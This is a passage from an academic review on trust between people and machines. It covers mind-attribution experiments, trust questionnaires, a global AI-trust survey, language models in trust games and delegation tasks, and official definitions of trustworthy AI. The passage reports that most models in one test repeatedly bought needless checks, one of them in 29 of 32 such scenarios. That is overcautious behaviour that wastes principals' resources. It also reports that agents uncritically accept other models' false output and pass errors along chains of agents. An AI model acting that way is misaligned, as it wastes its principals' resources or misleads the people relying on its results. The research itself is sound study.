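Participants also lost nothing by answering the quiz wrongly, so by Vereschak and colleagues' standard their switching showed at most confidence in the advice rather than trust. The results also cannot show who trusted the advice too much, because switching on every disagreement would have produced about the same score as never switching. Participants' first answers were right 62.7% of the time and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. Each question had only two possible answers, so when the participant and the adviser disagreed, each was right about half the time.

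None of these correlations shows that attributing a mental state to a machine causes people to trust it more or less. A third factor could affect both. People who often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and also took less of its advice. Whatever draws people to these apps might explain the slight negative correlation between attributing consciousness and taking advice, even if neither affects the other. Trust could also affect belief, since a person who has come to depend on a chatbot may start to think of it as someone. To test these explanations, researchers have to change what people believe about a machine and see whether their trust changes too.

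### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch one of three short videos or none. The first video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. The second presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. The videos otherwise had the same introduction, conclusion, narrator and style. Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities from 1 to 7.

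The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, and of the capacities that Chen and colleagues call emotional. The cognitive average was 5.00 in the companion group and 4.47 in the other groups. The emotional average was 2.15 in the companion group and 1.62 in the others. Ratings of bodily capacities hardly differed. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard.

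The "emotional" group also includes having intentions, holding beliefs and being self-aware, because people who rated one of these highly tended to rate the others highly too. Philosophers separate these capacities when they ask whether a trustee needs experiences or only commitments, but the averages cannot show which of them matters to ordinary people.

Stated trust did not rise with the capacities people attributed to the models. People who had watched the companion video rated their trust in the models' output at 4.31 on average, against 4.77 for those who had watched the tool video. The other two groups fell in between. The tool video described tasks that language models do well, which could have raised trust without changing anyone's view of the models' minds. The results therefore do not establish that seeing a mind in a machine reduces trust.

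Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and also tested whether they relied on a model's answers. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, after reading answers from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contained a contradiction. The companion video again led participants to attribute more capacities to machines, but it had no detectable effect on how much they relied on Theta. Participants in all four groups gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time.

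Participants in this second study who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, whereas attributed emotional capacities made no clear difference. This matches Colombatto and colleagues' finding. The companion video raised cognitive ratings but not reliance, though the expected effect on reliance was tiny. If the relation between ratings and agreement were causal, a half-point rise in cognitive ratings would increase agreement by only about one and a half percentage points, which the experiment could easily have missed.

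The quality of Theta's answers mattered more than the videos. Participants agreed with 85% of its consistent answers and 62% of its self-contradictory ones. Those who had watched the machine video agreed with only 57% of the contradictory answers, so thinking about how a model works may have made them more alert. But no group was good at spotting false answers that were consistent. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer only about a quarter of the time.

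If a taxi company gave its cars friendly personalities, this might therefore change what passengers say about the cars' minds more than how closely they watch the road. This is a guess, because answering a trivia question involves no danger, and a passenger who feels that the car is looking after her might relax in a way that can't be measured with a quiz.

### Performance trust and moral trust

In both studies, people answered single questions about how much they trusted a system, so their answers don't show what they trusted it to do or be. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe how they developed a questionnaire for human-robot research that separates some of these possibilities. The current version has 20 items in two groups. Performance trust covers reliability and competence, and moral trust covers being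 ethical, transparent and benevolent. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), which reports studies using the questionnaire, lists the items for benevolence as "benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill". A passenger who filled it in would therefore have to say whether her taxi has goodwill, which Baier thought essential to trust.

Each item also has a box marked "Does Not Fit", which people can tick instead of answering if they think the word makes no sense for the machine in question. Malle and Ullman report that people tick this box more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral items. They suggest that researchers could use the performance items alone for a self-driving car but might need the moral ones for a robot that talks.

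For the dispute over definitions, the number of people who tick the "Does Not Fit" box is more informative than the average rating, but the scoring leaves it out. In *MDMT*, Ullman and Malle (2019) tell researchers using the first version to treat each "Does Not Fit" as a missing value. Suppose 100 passengers rate whether a taxi "has integrity" from 0 to 7. If 80 tick the box and the other 20 give it a 5, the average is 5. Anyone who saw only the average would think passengers credit the taxi with a good deal of integrity, when most of them think the word doesn't apply to it.

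As Malle and Ullman say, the questionnaire measures perceived trustworthiness rather than trust itself. A person can think a machine competent and ethical without being willing to depend on it. The ratings also may not be entirely separate, since people who rate a robot highly on one set of items usually rate it highly on the others, and the five sets often reduce statistically to the two broad groups. But when researchers told participants that a robot or person had been kind, ratings of benevolence changed more than the rest.

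*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that the developers tested the questionnaire on written descriptions of robots, so it may not work when people meet a real one. One experiment with a real robot, controlled by a hidden operator, gives limited evidence that it does work. According to *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), moral trust dropped after the robot violated people's trust (p = 0.003), while performance trust did not change significantly (p = 0.07). But the researchers had to discard 10 of their 24 participants because of technical problems, and with only 14 left, they may well have missed a real drop in performance trust.

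Malle and Ullman also studied the vocabulary of trust. They asked 92 people to sort 41 trust-related terms into two to six groups of their own. About three quarters of participants made at least four groups. The most common names they gave these groups were "moral", "competent", "honest", "dependable" and "caring". This suggests that the language of trustworthiness covers both skill and character. It does not show that trust requires both, because the researchers chose the terms and deliberately included some about benevolence. Grouping "kind" with "caring" and "skilled" with "capable" also shows that a person knows what those words mean, which is compatible with any view of what trust is.

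### Using AI without being willing to trust it

The largest recent survey comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that helped to pay for it. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because of positive expectations about how it will operate, which is close to Mayer and colleagues' definition. They count willingness to rely on a system's output and willingness to share information with it as signs of trust.

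In the survey described in Melbourne Business School's press release *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), 66% of respondents said they deliberately use AI on a regular basis, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Another 35% were unwilling, and 19% were neither. The press release says that more than half of people are "unwilling" to trust AI, which is true only if the undecided count as unwilling.

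At least 20% of respondents must use AI regularly without being willing to trust it, because regular users outnumber people willing to trust it by 20 percentage points. The share could be as high as 54%, if everyone unwilling to trust AI uses it regularly anyway. Many of these people seem to use AI for lack of an alternative, like the passenger who takes the taxi because the last bus has gone, although some may simply find it convenient.

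People may use AI for one task and not trust it for another, so the gap does not show that they all rely on something they distrust. Someone might use a chatbot every day to word party invitations, where a mistake does no harm, but be unwilling to give it her medical history. The survey asked about some applications separately, and 52% of respondents were willing to trust AI in healthcare, compared with 42% in human resources. But each of these applications still covers many different tasks.

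The survey also found a difference between trust in a system's performance and trust in its safety. Of all respondents, 65% agreed that AI systems have the technical ability to give accurate and reliable output, while 52% agreed that they are safe and ethically sound. In Finland, half thought that AI provides a helpful service, but only a third thought that it is safe and secure to use. This difference roughly resembles the one between Malle and Ullman's two kinds of trust, but people can doubt that a system is safe without thinking about its character. For example, a passenger who worries about her privacy is probably thinking of the taxi company rather than the vehicle.

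Trust in AI has fallen even as people have gained experience with it. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43% by 2024, and the share who saw them as trustworthy from 63% to 56%. Gillespie and colleagues think people have learned more about what the systems can and cannot do. If so, some of the decline may reflect better-calibrated trust.

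### Ordinary usage as evidence

These respondents' answers show at least that questions about trusting machines make sense to them. But the answers are weak evidence against the claim that people can trust only conscious agents, because people usually try to answer what a researcher asks. The global survey's three percentages add up to 100, so they include no category for anyone who thinks that AI is not the kind of thing people trust or distrust. Such a person might well have said that she was unwilling to trust AI. On Hawley's theory, she would be right not to trust AI but wrong to distrust it. The 35% figure does not distinguish her from someone who fears AI.

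When a questionnaire lets people reject a question, they do so selectively. Malle and Ullman's results suggest that ordinary speakers readily call a simple machine reliable but are less ready to call it sincere or principled. Those who think cars can be trusted can argue from this that performance trust is a kind of trust, while those who disagree can argue that speakers leave out exactly the part that makes trust different from reliance.

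What people apply a word to depends on what they believe about the world as well as on what the word means. A child who says that a waxwork is asleep knows what "asleep" means but is mistaken about the waxwork. Likewise, a user who says she trusts a chatbot because it cares about her may be using "trust" in Baier's sense but be wrong that the chatbot cares. Counting how many people say they trust AI therefore cannot show what they mean by "trust".

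The most informative participants are those who attribute no mind to the machine. In Colombatto and colleagues' study, 43% of participants gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness. Attributed consciousness correlated weakly enough with stated general trust that many of them could still have said they trusted its advice. If they did, they were not mistaking the machine for something with a mind, as a child might. A philosopher who holds that only agents can be trusted would have to say that they were speaking loosely or using "trust" in another sense.

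Researchers could test which of these is right by finding passengers who deny that a driverless taxi has experiences, goodwill or commitments, and asking whether they trust it. They could then ask those who said yes whether "rely on" would express the same thing. If most said it would, this would support the view that people use "trust" loosely for machines. If most said they meant something more, such as no longer having to think about the car, this would support Nguyen's view that one kind of trust needs no goodwill. The answers might differ between languages, since the words used to translate "trust" may not all mean exactly the same thing.

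Even a clear survey result would show only what concept people have, and agreement with ordinary language is just one of de Fine Licht and Brülde's eight conditions for a good definition. How people use a word also can't establish whether an attitude is justified. Even if every passenger said that a driverless taxi betrayed them by running a red light, they could be wrong to feel betrayed.

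## Whether a machine can trust

A driverless taxi also depends on others. It may turn into a street because another car has reported it clear, and it can't pull away safely unless the passenger has shut her door. Engineers have long wanted programs to judge whom to depend on. The 2016 review by Abbass and colleagues lists three uses for models of trust inside artificial agents: deciding whether to delegate a task, deciding whether to cooperate, and detecting deceit. Language models now hand work to one another, and researchers have begun to test them as trustors. How to interpret the results depends on what an agent needs in order to trust.

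### A free choice to depend on another

Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, treat autonomy as necessary for trust. By their definition, an agent trusts when it makes itself vulnerable, of its own free will, by delegating a task to another autonomous agent or to itself. The other agent must be able to refuse the task. They model this as a game in which the trustor faces a wager like the passenger's. The trustee earns Z by honoring the trust and a larger amount, W, by defecting, so W − Z measures its temptation to defect.

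A taxi whose software makes it accept every report from the company's other cars does not trust them in this sense, because it has no decision to make. A taxi has a decision to make if it can choose between acting on the report, slowing down to look for itself, and taking another street. Abbass and colleagues define autonomy as freedom to decide according to the agent's own "internal laws and values", and this second taxi's software contains rules for weighing its options. Engineers chose those rules, but parents and teachers also gave the passenger many of her values. A critic who objects that the rules are not the taxi's own therefore has to explain what further control people have over their values.

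The paper gives two very different standards for whether a machine can trust. The looser one requires only that a delegator be able to delegate tasks, which makes trust hardly more than delegation. An office program that sends each document to an idle printer meets it. But the paper also says that both parties must understand what trust is, and that machines have no free will, which is why people blame the manufacturer when a machine fails. No machine in 2015 could trust anyone by this stricter standard.

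### Beliefs about competence and willingness

Castelfranchi and Falcone rejected the idea that trust is only a probability. In their account, the trustor must have a goal and believe that the trustee is both able and willing to do what the goal requires. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) calls these two beliefs competence trust and disposition trust, and expresses them as probabilities so that trust can have degrees.

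The taxi could use these two beliefs to choose its precautions, much as a passenger uses her beliefs about the taxi. Suppose it has stopped on a busy road and needs the passenger to get out on the pavement side. If she can't open that door because her arm is broken, the taxi should open it for her. If she can open it but wants to get out on the traffic side to reach a bar, the taxi should lock the door on that side.

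Much of the work on artificial trust concerns belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that store information, goals and current plans separately. Whether the stored information amounts to belief is disputed. If a belief is a state that records how things are and guides action towards a goal, the taxi's entry about its passenger is a simple belief. The entry is not a belief if Searle is right that only conscious beings have thoughts about anything.

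Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, looked for something like this structure inside GPT-J-6B, a small open language model. They used one-line stories in which a software engineer, Katherine, either did or did not show an attitude towards her colleague Alice. For each concept, such as trust, competence or willingness, they took the average difference between the model's internal activity on the two sets of stories as the concept's direction. The direction for trust was closest, on average, to the directions for the concepts in Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, followed by those in Marsh's.

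This is evidence about how the model represents trust between two people in a story. It does not show that the model trusts Katherine, Alice or anyone else, just as finding a direction representing hunger would not show that the model was hungry.

### What a machine could lose

If trusting requires having something to lose, it is doubtful that a machine without welfare can trust. When a self-driving taxi acts on a false report and hits a barrier, the passenger gets hurt and the company pays for the repairs, but the taxi is no worse off in any way that matters to it.

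One reply is that the loss can fall on someone else, as when parents trust a babysitter although the baby would suffer most from his mistakes. But the parents care what happens to the baby, so they would lose something too. The passenger who sent an empty taxi round the block, and did not care whether it came back, only predicted that it would. A machine to which nothing matters likewise seems able only to predict, not to trust.

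Another reply is that failing at a goal is itself a loss. Biccheri and colleagues say that a trustor is more vulnerable the more she values her goal, and the taxi's software can assign a large penalty to a collision. But failing at a goal can't be enough to make something vulnerable. A thermostat fails to keep a room at 20 degrees when someone opens a window, and it would be odd to call the thermostat vulnerable to that person. Unlike the thermostat, the taxi represents the collision in advance, compares it with other outcomes and requires better evidence before taking a riskier street. Similarly, in the wager model, the passenger's possible loss raised the probability of success that she needed.

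Failing at a goal counts as vulnerability if a possible loss only has to affect the trustor's decisions, but not if it has to leave the trustor worse off. Some philosophers think that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are fulfilled, and they could say that a machine with desires has welfare too. They would still have to show that a cost in a route planner is a desire.

Theories that tie trust to betrayal disagree about whether the taxi can trust a passenger. On Holton's account, a machine without feelings can't trust even an honest passenger, because it can't be ready to feel betrayed. On Hawley's account, the taxi could trust a passenger who has promised to shut the door, if the taxi has beliefs about promises.

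### Language models in the trust game

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had language models play a version of the trust game. The first player gets $10 and decides how much to send to the second. The amount sent triples, and the second player can return some of it. Each model played as 53 people, each with a name, age, job and background, and wrote out its beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing an amount.

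GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 when the second player could return money and $6.30 when the player could not, so the prospect of a return accounts for only about $0.60. People in an earlier study sent $6.00 and $3.60, a difference of $2.40. Most of what GPT-4 sent therefore looks like generosity, and using the amount sent to measure trust would overstate GPT-4's trust far more than people's.

According to Plebe (2026), in *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, critics also object that such games may confuse trust with a taste for risk. Xie and colleagues offered a bet with a 46% chance of success, which depended either on another player or on pure chance. GPT-4 took the bet in 72% of cases when it depended on a player and in 21% when it depended on chance. A taste for risk alone would have made the two figures equal. People in an earlier experiment also took the bet more often when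 it depended on a person, by 54% to 29%. Betrayal aversion would predict the opposite, so results in these games seem to depend heavily on how the experimenter poses the choice.

The harder problem is that GPT-4 had no money to lose. It produced decisions for imaginary people who did, much as a novelist can decide, without trusting anyone, how much a generous character would lend a stranger. Xie and colleagues asked whether language models can simulate human trust, and their results support a fairly positive answer for GPT-4, but a model can simulate a trustor without being one.

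### Reported trust and actual delegation

Plebe compared what 19 language models reported about their own trust with what they did when they had tasks to delegate. The models first answered a 12-item questionnaire written for people, with statements such as "It is easy for me to trust others." They rated each item ten times on a scale from 1 to 7. Nearly all gave similar, fairly high ratings, close to or a little above the human average of 5.03. Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, reported much less trust than the rest.

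In the simulation, each model managed a team of six agents fighting a fire or running a farm or school. The program offered the agents one at a time, and the model accepted or declined each one for the current task. The model then read a description of the outcome and revised its written notes on the agent it had chosen.

Each agent had a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each of capability, reliability and willingness, and each task gave these qualities weights of 1, 2 and 4 in some order. For a task that weights capability at 1, reliability at 2 and willingness at 4, an agent with scores of 0, 1 and 2 has a match of (1 × 0) + (2 × 1) + (4 × 2) = 10 and succeeds 99% of the time. An agent with scores of 2, 1 and 0 has a match of 4 and succeeds 1% of the time. The models were not given these numbers and had to infer from text descriptions which agents suited which tasks.

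Llama-2-7B, which had reported the least trust, delegated the most, accepting 74% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B reported high trust but accepted only 24% of the time. Plebe concludes that the questionnaire does not predict delegation. This conclusion is based on reversals in particular models, which are large enough to rule out using the questionnaire alone. Plebe explains that developers train models to be agreeable, so the models endorse statements that sound kind.

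The acceptance rate reflects how well a model judges the agents as well as how willing it is to trust them. Three of the six agents suited any given task, so a model that recognised every good match would accept about half the offers. GPT-4o-mini accepted 49%, with almost the same rate in all three settings, and accepted suitable agents far more often than unsuitable ones. Llama-2-7B kept accepting agents that were likely to fail, though it still completed about 70% of its tasks. Gemma-2-9B accepted only 10% of offers and had the lowest success rate, because it often left a task with no agent to do it.

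The models also needed help to use the evidence. Plebe repeated the simulation without the notes on how each agent had done at each task, then without either the notes or any mention of capability, reliability or willingness. Acceptance rates fell in both versions, and in the second they bore little relation to how well an agent suited a task. If anything in this experiment held beliefs about the agents, it was the model together with the notes that Plebe's program kept for it.

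### Newer models and the price of checking

Plebe's models were small or old by the time the study appeared in May 2026, and this kind of behaviour changes quickly. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found a similar gap in eight models from 2024. The models gave higher trust ratings to human experts than to algorithms, but when asked to bet $100 on whichever had the better record, they favoured the algorithm, often even when it had been right half the time and the human 90% of the time. In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated the tests on six newer models, which were much better at betting on the stronger predictor and whose ratings slightly favoured algorithms.

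*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test. In each of 324 scenarios, seven models decided three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. The instructions described how the partner might behave and gave the cost of every option, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at each step. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice had a slightly higher immediate cost but revealed more about the partner.

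| Model | Scenarios with all three decisions optimal | Best first choice when learning was worth its cost (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 3 |

Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly paid for checks that were not worth the price. In one scenario, a check cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by 0.046, and the other six models bought it. They faced the same kind of decision as the passenger choosing whether to watch the road, and they were too cautious. Across 32 scenarios in which no check was worthwhile, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29. More than half of all the unnecessary checks would have been useless even if free, because no result could have changed what the model should do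 next.

Claude Sonnet 5's results also show why counting checks is a poor way to measure trust. In seven pairs of matched scenarios, it always bought a worthwhile audit when one was offered, but never divided the work differently when that would have taught it as much. Ignorance of the odds was only part of the problem. When Chu and Huang gave GPT-6 Luna the exact probabilities for its partners in a smaller set of scenarios, it corrected four of six mistakes but made three new ones. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, a machine can have the right beliefs about a trustee and still depend on it too much or too little.

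### Agents that accept each other's work

*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that language models rely too heavily on the opinions of other models, even when these are false or contradict information they already have, and make poor use of those models' track records.

*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how such errors could spread. Systems such as ChatDev and MetaGPT divide a programming job among several agents. One drafts the requirements, another designs the software, and others write and test it. Each agent works from the previous one's output, with limited checking in between. An assumption that was harmless during design discussions becomes hard to remove once agents have written code that depends on it. A developer who approves the finished program relies on every earlier step, including ones she never read. The paper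 offers a framework for analysing such cases and reports no experiment, so it does not measure how often errors spread this way.

Delegation between agents could often go wrong, even when each agent is fairly reliable. If each of ten agents in a chain does its part correctly 90% of the time and one error spoils the result, the chain succeeds about 35% of the time. If a check at each step catches and fixes half the errors, it succeeds about 60% of the time. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) finds the same pattern when agents delegate based on advertised skills, with performance falling much faster without a check at every hand-over. The agents need not be lying, because they can be honestly mistaken about their own abilities.

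Agents may check too much in one setting and too little in another because they check when checking is mentioned in their instructions. Chu and Huang listed checks, with a price, among the options. An agent in a chain usually receives a document and an instruction to produce the next one, with no mention of questioning the document.

Taddeo's concept of e-trust describes interactions that save an agent effort, so it would cover an agent that skips a check it could have made, but not one that accepts whatever it receives because it has no way to check and no estimate of its partner's trustworthiness.

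### Relying, trusting and being conscious

A machine relies on another if it acts on the assumption that the other will do its part. The agents in the software chains do this, since a testing agent's work makes sense only if the coding agent has produced a program. So does every model that delegated a task in Plebe's simulation, including Llama-2-7B.

A functional definition of trust, drawn from Castelfranchi and Falcone and from the wager, requires more. The machine must have an alternative to depending on the trustee. It must also have an estimate of the trustee's competence or willingness that changes with evidence and affects whether it accepts the risk of a worse outcome. GPT-4o-mini meets these conditions in Plebe's simulation if a failed task counts as a worse outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol meets them more clearly in Chu and Huang's scenarios, where failure has a stated cost. The models that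 bought needless checks can meet them too, because the definition does not require trust to be well calibrated.

Llama-2-7B is harder to classify. Ignoring evidence does not rule out trust, since gullible people trust too. But gullible people also show their trust in other ways, such as being shocked when someone cheats them. Llama-2-7B's high rate of delegation is much weaker evidence of trust, since a program that answered yes at random three times in four would delegate about as often. The questionnaires and the trust game don't help classify it, because neither agreeing with a statement about trust nor playing a trusting character is a way of depending on anyone.

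None of these results is evidence that a machine has experiences, or that it lacks them. The program Chu and Huang used to calculate the best choices would score 100% on their test, and nobody supposes it is conscious, while people, who are conscious, ignore track records and pay for pointless checks. Anyone who thinks beliefs require experiences can still deny that GPT-5.6 Sol trusts its partners, but its test results are not evidence for or against that view of belief.

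## How standards bodies and researchers choose a working definition

Regulators and experimenters adopt a working definition of people's trust in machines that serves a purpose, such as measurement or regulation, without claiming to settle what trust really is. A programmer does much the same when giving an agent an estimate of its partner's competence without deciding whether the agent really believes anything. The choice of definition affects what a taxi company has to prove about its cars and what a psychologist has to ask the people who ride in them.

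### What the official documents define

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) after receiving more than 500 comments on a first draft. The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. According to Zanotti and colleagues, it expands this definition with four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It derives seven requirements from them. People must keep their agency and be able to oversee the system, which must be technically robust and safe. It must protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, and respect diversity and treat people fairly. It must also benefit society and the environment, and someone must be accountable for it.

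A machine can't meet all of these requirements by itself. A driverless taxi can be robust if its brakes work in the rain, but accountability requires someone who will answer for a crash, which the car can't do. Although the guidelines apply the word "trustworthy" to AI, their requirements cover the whole taxi service. Sanchez, Russo and Conover (2025), writing about trust and the EU's AI Act, likewise conclude that trustworthiness belongs to a network in which people still play a fundamental role, not to the artefact alone.

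The guidelines influenced both the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act and the law the EU adopted in 2024. One of the Act's aims is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and a non-binding introductory passage repeats the seven requirements as principles. But lawmakers left "trustworthy" out of the Act's list of definitions. Instead, they imposed specific duties for high-risk systems, on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. These duties apply whether or not anyone can trust a machine in Baier's sense.

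The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define trustworthiness more generally, as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", in their 2022 technical specification 5723. This is a property of the machine, but what the machine must do to have it depends on the people it affects. The passenger expects the taxi to get her home, its owner expects it to earn money, and a cyclist who isn't a customer expects it not to hit him. The word "verifiable" excludes anything an inspector can't check, such as good intentions. One weakness of the definition is that a company could meet people's expectations by lowering them, for example by warning passengers that its cars often brake for no reason.

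The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists characteristics of trustworthy AI rather than giving a single definition. In the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, trustworthy systems are valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest, and warns that the characteristics can conflict and that their importance varies with the setting. For example, a taxi that records every journey in detail makes crashes easier to explain but gives its passengers less privacy. The list doesn't determine how to balance the two.

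None of these texts defines an attitude, so a taxi that nobody dares to enter could still be trustworthy by all of them.

### The charge of nonsense

Thomas Metzinger, who belonged to the EU expert group, objected to its central phrase. Zanotti and colleagues quote him as calling the idea of trustworthy AI "first and foremost, conceptual nonsense", because "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". On his view, machines cannot be untrustworthy either, so it makes no sense to ask whether one is trustworthy.

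The group could have accepted Metzinger's objection, called its subject "acceptable AI", and kept all seven requirements. But the objection does challenge the claim that a machine which meets them deserves trust, since Metzinger could say that meeting them only makes it acceptable to use.

Zanotti and colleagues reply that we should first ask what the phrase is for. Accuracy and resistance to attack come under only one of the seven requirements, technical robustness and safety. The other six cover matters that "reliable" leaves out, so regulators need another word. Their main example is software that detects skin cancer. In tests such programs can match or outperform doctors, but some do significantly worse on dark skin, and it is virtually impossible to reconstruct how they reach a diagnosis. Like *Trust in Medical AI*, Zanotti and colleagues propose separate but overlapping concepts of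 trust in people and trust in AI.

The skin cancer example supports them less than it seems to. A program that misses tumours on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, so a careful test of reliability would already count against it. A better example would be a program that is equally accurate for everyone but was trained on patients' records without their consent. Reliability doesn't cover this fault, but that doesn't make "trustworthy" the right word for a program without the fault. Zanotti and colleagues admit that people could use a completely different word for AI, or treat talk of trusting it as a metaphor. They keep the word because they think the two kinds of trust have enough in common.

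Ori Freiman (2022) gives a more practical reply in *Making sense of the conceptual nonsense 'trustworthy AI'*. He takes seriously the worry that the phrase "trustworthy AI" assigns responsibility to things that cannot bear it, but he expects people to keep using the phrase whatever philosophers say. He would rather scholars study the power relations behind it and why people distrust AI.

### Trust as belief in a contract

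An experimenter needs a definition that applies to one person and one machine. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) offers one for computer scientists who often say that explanations make people trust AI but seldom define trust. Under this definition, a person trusts an AI model to keep a contract if she perceives it as capable of this and accepts vulnerability to what it does. The contract can be any behaviour that people expect of the model, stated or assumed.

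Under this definition, a person can trust a model only if she perceives a risk to herself. The commuter who no longer thinks about crashing would therefore not trust her car, as on Luhmann's account.

This condition also excludes many experiments. Jacovi and colleagues examined seven sets of language tasks that researchers use to study whether people can interpret a program's answers. They estimated how much a person would have to read for each task and considered whether a wrong answer would do any harm. Only two or three of the seven required enough effort and carried enough risk to make questions about trust meaningful. One of these was determining from a clinical trial report whether the treatment had a significant effect. They argue that asking people whether they trust a program on trivial tasks measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

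Jacovi and colleagues also insist that researchers state the contract. They imagine a program that answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. A user would be foolish to trust it in general. But if an explanation shows her that it is usually right about one kind of case and usually wrong about another, she can trust it to be right about the first kind, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

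They suggest taking contracts from the EU requirements, so that experimenters can draw questions from a list meant for regulators. An experimenter could ask whether the passenger trusts the taxi to keep the record of her journeys private, or to serve every district equally. Crash statistics would not help her judge either.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the machine's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a passenger trusts a taxi because its dashboard screen looks expensive. The taxi may well be safe, since a company that can afford good screens can probably afford good sensors. But she would trust it just as much if the sensors were poor, so her trust is unwarranted. To test for this, they propose measuring people's trust, making the machine better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

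This test would be hard to apply to machines that seldom fail. If a software change raised the rate of serious failures from one in 10,000 rides to one in 1,000, a passenger who took 20 rides would still have a 98% chance of seeing none. Her trust would probably not change, even if she had based it entirely on how the car drives. Trust based on accident figures would change, but only after someone had collected and published the new figures.

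Jacovi and colleagues limit their definition to automation that the user credits with intentions, and say that trust in other automation can count as reliance. The definition by Mayer and colleagues has a similar condition about volition. Under this limit, a passenger who regards her taxi as a clever appliance only relies on it, so the definition still raises the question of minds, which the idea of a contract had seemed to make unnecessary. But a researcher who studies taxis could drop the limit, because the rest of the definition doesn't depend on it. The passenger would still have someone to complain to, because Jacovi and colleagues take the contract to imply an obligation on the developer.

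### Trust as efficient reliance

Ferrario points out that the concept of reliance is uncontroversial, but theories of trust keep running into counterexamples. He therefore begins by asking what people want from relying on AI. They want their reliance to be appropriate, which means following the system when it is right and their own judgement when it is wrong. They also want it to be efficient, so that it doesn't waste time or effort, and calibrated, meaning that they rely on the system because of what it can really do.

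Bob, the lung specialist in his main example, uses an AI system to decide whether X-ray scans show COVID-19. Bob and his colleagues all accept the system's answers when they are right and override them when they are wrong. But Bob also compares the system's documentation with the latest research, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has had an engineer build him an interface for examining how the system works, because he says you can never be too sure. His colleagues get equally good results with much less effort, and it is natural to say that they trust the system more than he does.

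Ferrario treats this difference in efficiency as a difference in trust. He adopts the view of Taddeo and of Loi and colleagues that trust is a property of reliance and rises as people check less or become more confident. He adds that this property matters because people have limited time and attention.

The account also removes a circularity. Researchers often recommend calibrating trust to trustworthiness, but this advice is empty without a definition of trust in AI. Ferrario recommends calibrating reliance instead. He defines trustworthiness as a capability that gives people reasons to rely on the system with high levels of trust, by which he means little checking or great confidence. Researchers could then change one feature of a system and see how reliance changes. For example, they could add explanations to Bob's system and follow him and his colleagues for several months. Their trust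 might fall at first, because reading explanations takes time, and rise later if the explanations gave them good reasons to check less.

Ferrario admits that appropriate reliance is harder to measure in a hospital than in an experiment, because doctors don't know the right answer when they decide. He also acknowledges that his account still needs a theory of how people form their confidence in a system, and that nobody has yet tested the quantitative model systematically.

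The definition also has a problem with people who check too little. The driver who died at Mountain View left more to Autopilot than it could safely handle, so his reliance was not appropriate. If trust is the efficiency of appropriate reliance, he had no trust in Autopilot, and it would make no sense to ask whether he trusted it too much. Ferrario wants to allow for misplaced trust, since he mentions people who trust something highly without good reason. His view seems strongest if he says that trust is high whenever confidence is high and checking is low, and that it amounts to efficiency only when the reliance is also appropriate. But then efficiency is the benefit of well-placed trust rather than the definition of trust.

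### Choosing a concept for what it can do

Viehoff treats the choice of a definition as a design problem. He thinks we can ask which concept of trust would be best to have, as well as which one we have now. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they decided what should count as a planet partly by asking which definition would explain most, and excluded Pluto. Viehoff draws four requirements for a concept of trust from the philosophical literature.

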